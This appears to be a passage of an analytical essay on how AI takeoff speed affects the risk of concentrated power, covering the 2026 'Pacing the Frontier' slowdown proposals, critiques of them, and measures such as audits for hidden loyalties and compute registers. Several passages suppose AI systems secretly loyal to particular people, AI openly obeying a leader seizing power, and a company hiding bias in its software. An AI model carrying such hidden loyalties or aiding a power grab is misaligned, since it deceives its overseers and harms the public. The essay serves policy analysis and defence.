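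Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing a strategy that affects takeoff speed. For example, AI that closely imitates the brain might be hard to understand and control, which is a reason to avoid it if takeoff will be fast. But being hard to understand might also make it worse at improving itself, so developing it could make a fast takeoff less likely.

The case for a slow takeoff is weaker when the risk is concentrated power, because people trying to seize power can use the extra years as well as people trying to stop them. Nobody wants an AI system to cause a disaster, but a popular president who wants to weaken the courts has supporters who will help him do it. In the original example, a slow takeoff lowers total risk by only 3 points.

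How a government slows AI may matter more than the slowing itself. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of a fast takeoff from 50% to 30%, which reduces the total risk of concentrated power from 23.5% to 22.9%. If enforcement also entrenches officials, raising the chance of gradual capture in a slow takeoff from 18% to 20%, total risk rises to 24.3%. If the policy instead brings independent inspection that lowers that chance to 15%, total risk falls to 20.8%.

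The advice to work on fast takeoffs first is more convincing, at least for the lead-based route. Nobody could design, test and agree on an audit for hidden loyalties during a three-month takeoff, so that work has to happen beforehand. For gradual capture, the advice assumes that others can do the work later, but by then the regulators and universities who would do it might depend on the companies they were meant to study. The V-Dem Institute's record of democratic recoveries also suggests that even a slow capture may require an early response.

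Slowing AI today also doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents an argument that it could lead to a fast one, though its authors don't fully accept the argument. If a government bans large training runs while factories keep producing chips, the first company to train a model after the ban ends can use far more hardware at once, and capabilities may jump. One reader objected that technology mostly determines takeoff speed, so companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff.

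According to the same post, companies can coordinate more easily while only a handful are at the frontier. If a slowdown works better with fewer companies, its organisers have a reason to keep newcomers out, which could concentrate power.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their main worry was that automated AI research could move too fast for people to understand or control the results, while competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

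A copy of the first-day list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. So about three-quarters of the signatories worked for two companies that a slowdown might protect from competition. But the signatories also included Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse*. People who worry about concentrated power can evidently support building these tools, even if they might oppose some uses of them.

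Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and in September he made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and for governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but only if companies used the time for safety work.

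On 30 November, he followed this with an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he wants the government to be able to block models it considers unsafe. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety research, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

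Amodei's case for pacing is mainly about losing control of AI, but he has also addressed concentrated power. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports his unease at how suddenly and accidentally power had concentrated in the AI industry. In June he proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a ban would make a coup harder at any takeoff speed. In his September essay, he adds that a slower pace would give society more time to debate how to use AI.

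### Would a slowdown spread power out?

A compulsory wait could make a lead less valuable. Suppose a company needs three months to build each generation of AI, and its nearest rival is three months, or one full generation, behind. If both have to wait another three months before using a new model to build the next, each generation takes six months, and the same gap is only half a generation. Legislators and auditors also get twice as long to examine each model.

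The effect reverses if the rival ignores the rule. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a Chinese company nine months behind kept building a new generation of models every three months while the American companies took six, it would catch up after a year and a half and then take the lead.

Amodei proposes restricting China's supply of chips and its access to American technology. He says coordinated pacing could buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that he is asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China. Willison (2026) notes that Amodei also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train models on the output of another developer's models. These measures would remove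 some of the ways rivals catch up, so although takeoff might be slower, the risk from one side's lead would fall less than in the original example.

A slowdown can also widen the gap in access to AI between a company and the public. Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. This may prevent serious crimes, but if the company keeps using such models internally, its executives gain exclusive access to them. A 90-day waiting period that covers only the development of new models has a similar weakness, because a company could spend that time using its latest model for lobbying or political strategy.

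Other critics think the proposals would entrench today's leading companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford to comply with the rules. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that earns $100 million. Exempting small developers would help, but they would face the full cost just as they became serious competitors.

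In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that several of Amodei's ideas could be good but that they all benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because governments require it. He also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's own staff for similar work will eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei's later proposal to make evaluators compulsory partly answers Karpf, but it doesn't settle who would pay them or how much.

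A government that enforces a slowdown also gains power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in a quote published by Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An agency could extend the waiting period, so a president who controlled the agency could hold back a critic's company for a year and clear a friend's company after 60 days. Fixed waits would be harder to abuse but less useful when a model turned out to be dangerous. A right of appeal to a court would limit the abuse while keeping the power to extend the wait.

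Verification could add to the government's power. The New Indian Express notes that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. So inspectors would have to go inside, where they would learn a lot about the companies' work. If they reported only to the president, he would know more about advanced AI than Congress or any single company.

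A permanent ban would avoid some of these problems. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban that worked worldwide could prevent the largest capability gaps, but someone would still have to enforce it. It would also leave weaker AI available for surveillance, censorship and lobbying, so it would do less to prevent gradual capture.

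On balance, the proposals would probably make leads between American companies matter less and might preserve or increase the American lead over other countries. Their effect on gradual capture depends on who controls the inspectors and who can block models.

### Measures against each route

Governments and companies can also address a particular route to concentrated power without trying to change takeoff speed. The table compares four such measures. The last column is a judgment about how people might respond, since nobody has tested these measures against actual attempts to seize power with AI.

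| Measure | What it blocks best | Where power might go instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the best models with Congress and auditors | Exclusive access and biased advice | Recipients who misuse the models |
| Auditing models for hidden loyalties | Coups and gradual capture by secretly loyal AI | Leaders whom AI systems obey openly |
| Disclosing who uses which capabilities and how much computing power | Bought influence and secret preparations | The agency that collects the information |
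| Spreading income and ownership | Workers' loss of bargaining power | Whoever controls the payments or votes the shares |

In a fast takeoff, sharing access only helps if it happens quickly. If Congress receives a model three months after a company's executives do, the delay covers half of a six-month takeoff but hardly matters in one that lasts ten years. Hadshar also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more countries can run advanced AI. The main drawback is that dangerous capabilities reach more people. She acknowledges that a single developer would face less competitive pressure to neglect safety and that the risk of misuse would be lower, although a struggle to become that developer could itself be dangerous.

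Auditors look for hidden loyalties by examining how a company trained a model and testing whether it favors particular people. Such audits are useful at any takeoff speed, and they can detect harmful goals that a system has acquired by accident. But they don't help if the loyalty is open. A president who can't plant a secret loyalty in the army's AI might openly demand systems that follow his commands without exception. Hadshar therefore also recommends training AI to obey the law and checking its written instructions for gaps that would let it assist a power grab.

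Disclosing how computing power is used would help most in a slow takeoff, when people have time to act on what they learn. Suppose a public register shows that one company used 40% of its computing power on political work in the month before an election. Journalists could ask what the company was doing, and legislators could limit such use before the next election. But if only a government agency saw the register, the agency could use it to watch the opposition. Publishing the largest users' entries and exempting small users would reduce that danger.

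Hadshar also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, because employees can reveal what a register misses. Fisher points out that full automation would remove this check. Outside auditors would then need access to records of what the AI systems did and who instructed them.

Income and ownership reforms address the loss of workers' leverage. In June, Amodei suggested wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff, and possibly a universal basic income or universal capital accounts. Wage insurance helps people who move to lower-paid jobs, so it works only while such jobs exist. Tax incentives might preserve workers' ability to strike for a few more years.

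Capital accounts could last longer, but they might spread income without spreading control. If a public fund held shares in AI companies for 300 million people and one official voted all the shares, that official could become one of the most powerful people in the country. To prevent this, citizens would need to vote their own shares or choose among competing funds. Even then, owning shares would not stop the head of a laboratory from using a decisive lead to seize power within a month.

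Hadshar warns that oversight of companies could make it harder for companies to seize power but easier for officials. Several of these measures raise the same difficulty. Suppose company executives have an 8% chance of seizing power and officials have a 6% chance, and a new agency cuts the executives' chance to 3% but raises the officials' to 9%. Total risk then falls by only 2 points, from 14% to 12%. If courts and the legislature could check the agency well enough to keep the officials' chance at 6%, total risk would fall by 5 points, to 9%.

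Hadshar worries that warnings about power grabs could give ambitious people ideas, or lead them to seize power first because they expect their rivals to try. She therefore favors work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, over detailed descriptions of how to take control.

### Broad or targeted protection

Someone who doesn't know how fast takeoff will be might prefer a measure aimed at every route to concentrated power, but such a measure may be too weak to stop any of them. An agency with 100 inspectors could place 25 in each of four laboratories. If it also had to watch the army, the ministries and political donors, it might have too few people anywhere to notice a carefully hidden plan.

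In the original example, if a fast takeoff had a 20% chance, cutting the risk from every route by 20% would lower the total risk by 4.5 points. The foundation would lower it by 7.7 points if it halved the right route and by 3.6 if it halved the wrong one. If a fast takeoff had an 80% chance, the broad cut would lower the total by 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for halving the right route and 3.8 for the wrong one. At a 50% chance, a broad measure would have to cut every route by just over a quarter to match the 6-point reduction from halving the lead-based risk.

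The broad measure compares better if people blocked from one route to power turn to others. If half of the blocked lead-based risk returned this way, the targeted measure would reduce total risk by only 3 points. A broad measure that cut the risk from every route by 13%, and left no route unguarded, would reduce it by as much.

Several weak safeguards can also add up when a plan has many stages. In Hadshar's story, Apex had to win seats on the council, supply its software, keep the bias secret and get its merger approved. If a different safeguard had a 25% chance of stopping Apex at each stage, Apex would have only a 32% chance of getting past all four. This assumes the safeguards fail independently. If one agency ran them all, Apex would need to capture only that agency, so the protection is stronger when courts, legislators and outside auditors each run some of the safeguards.
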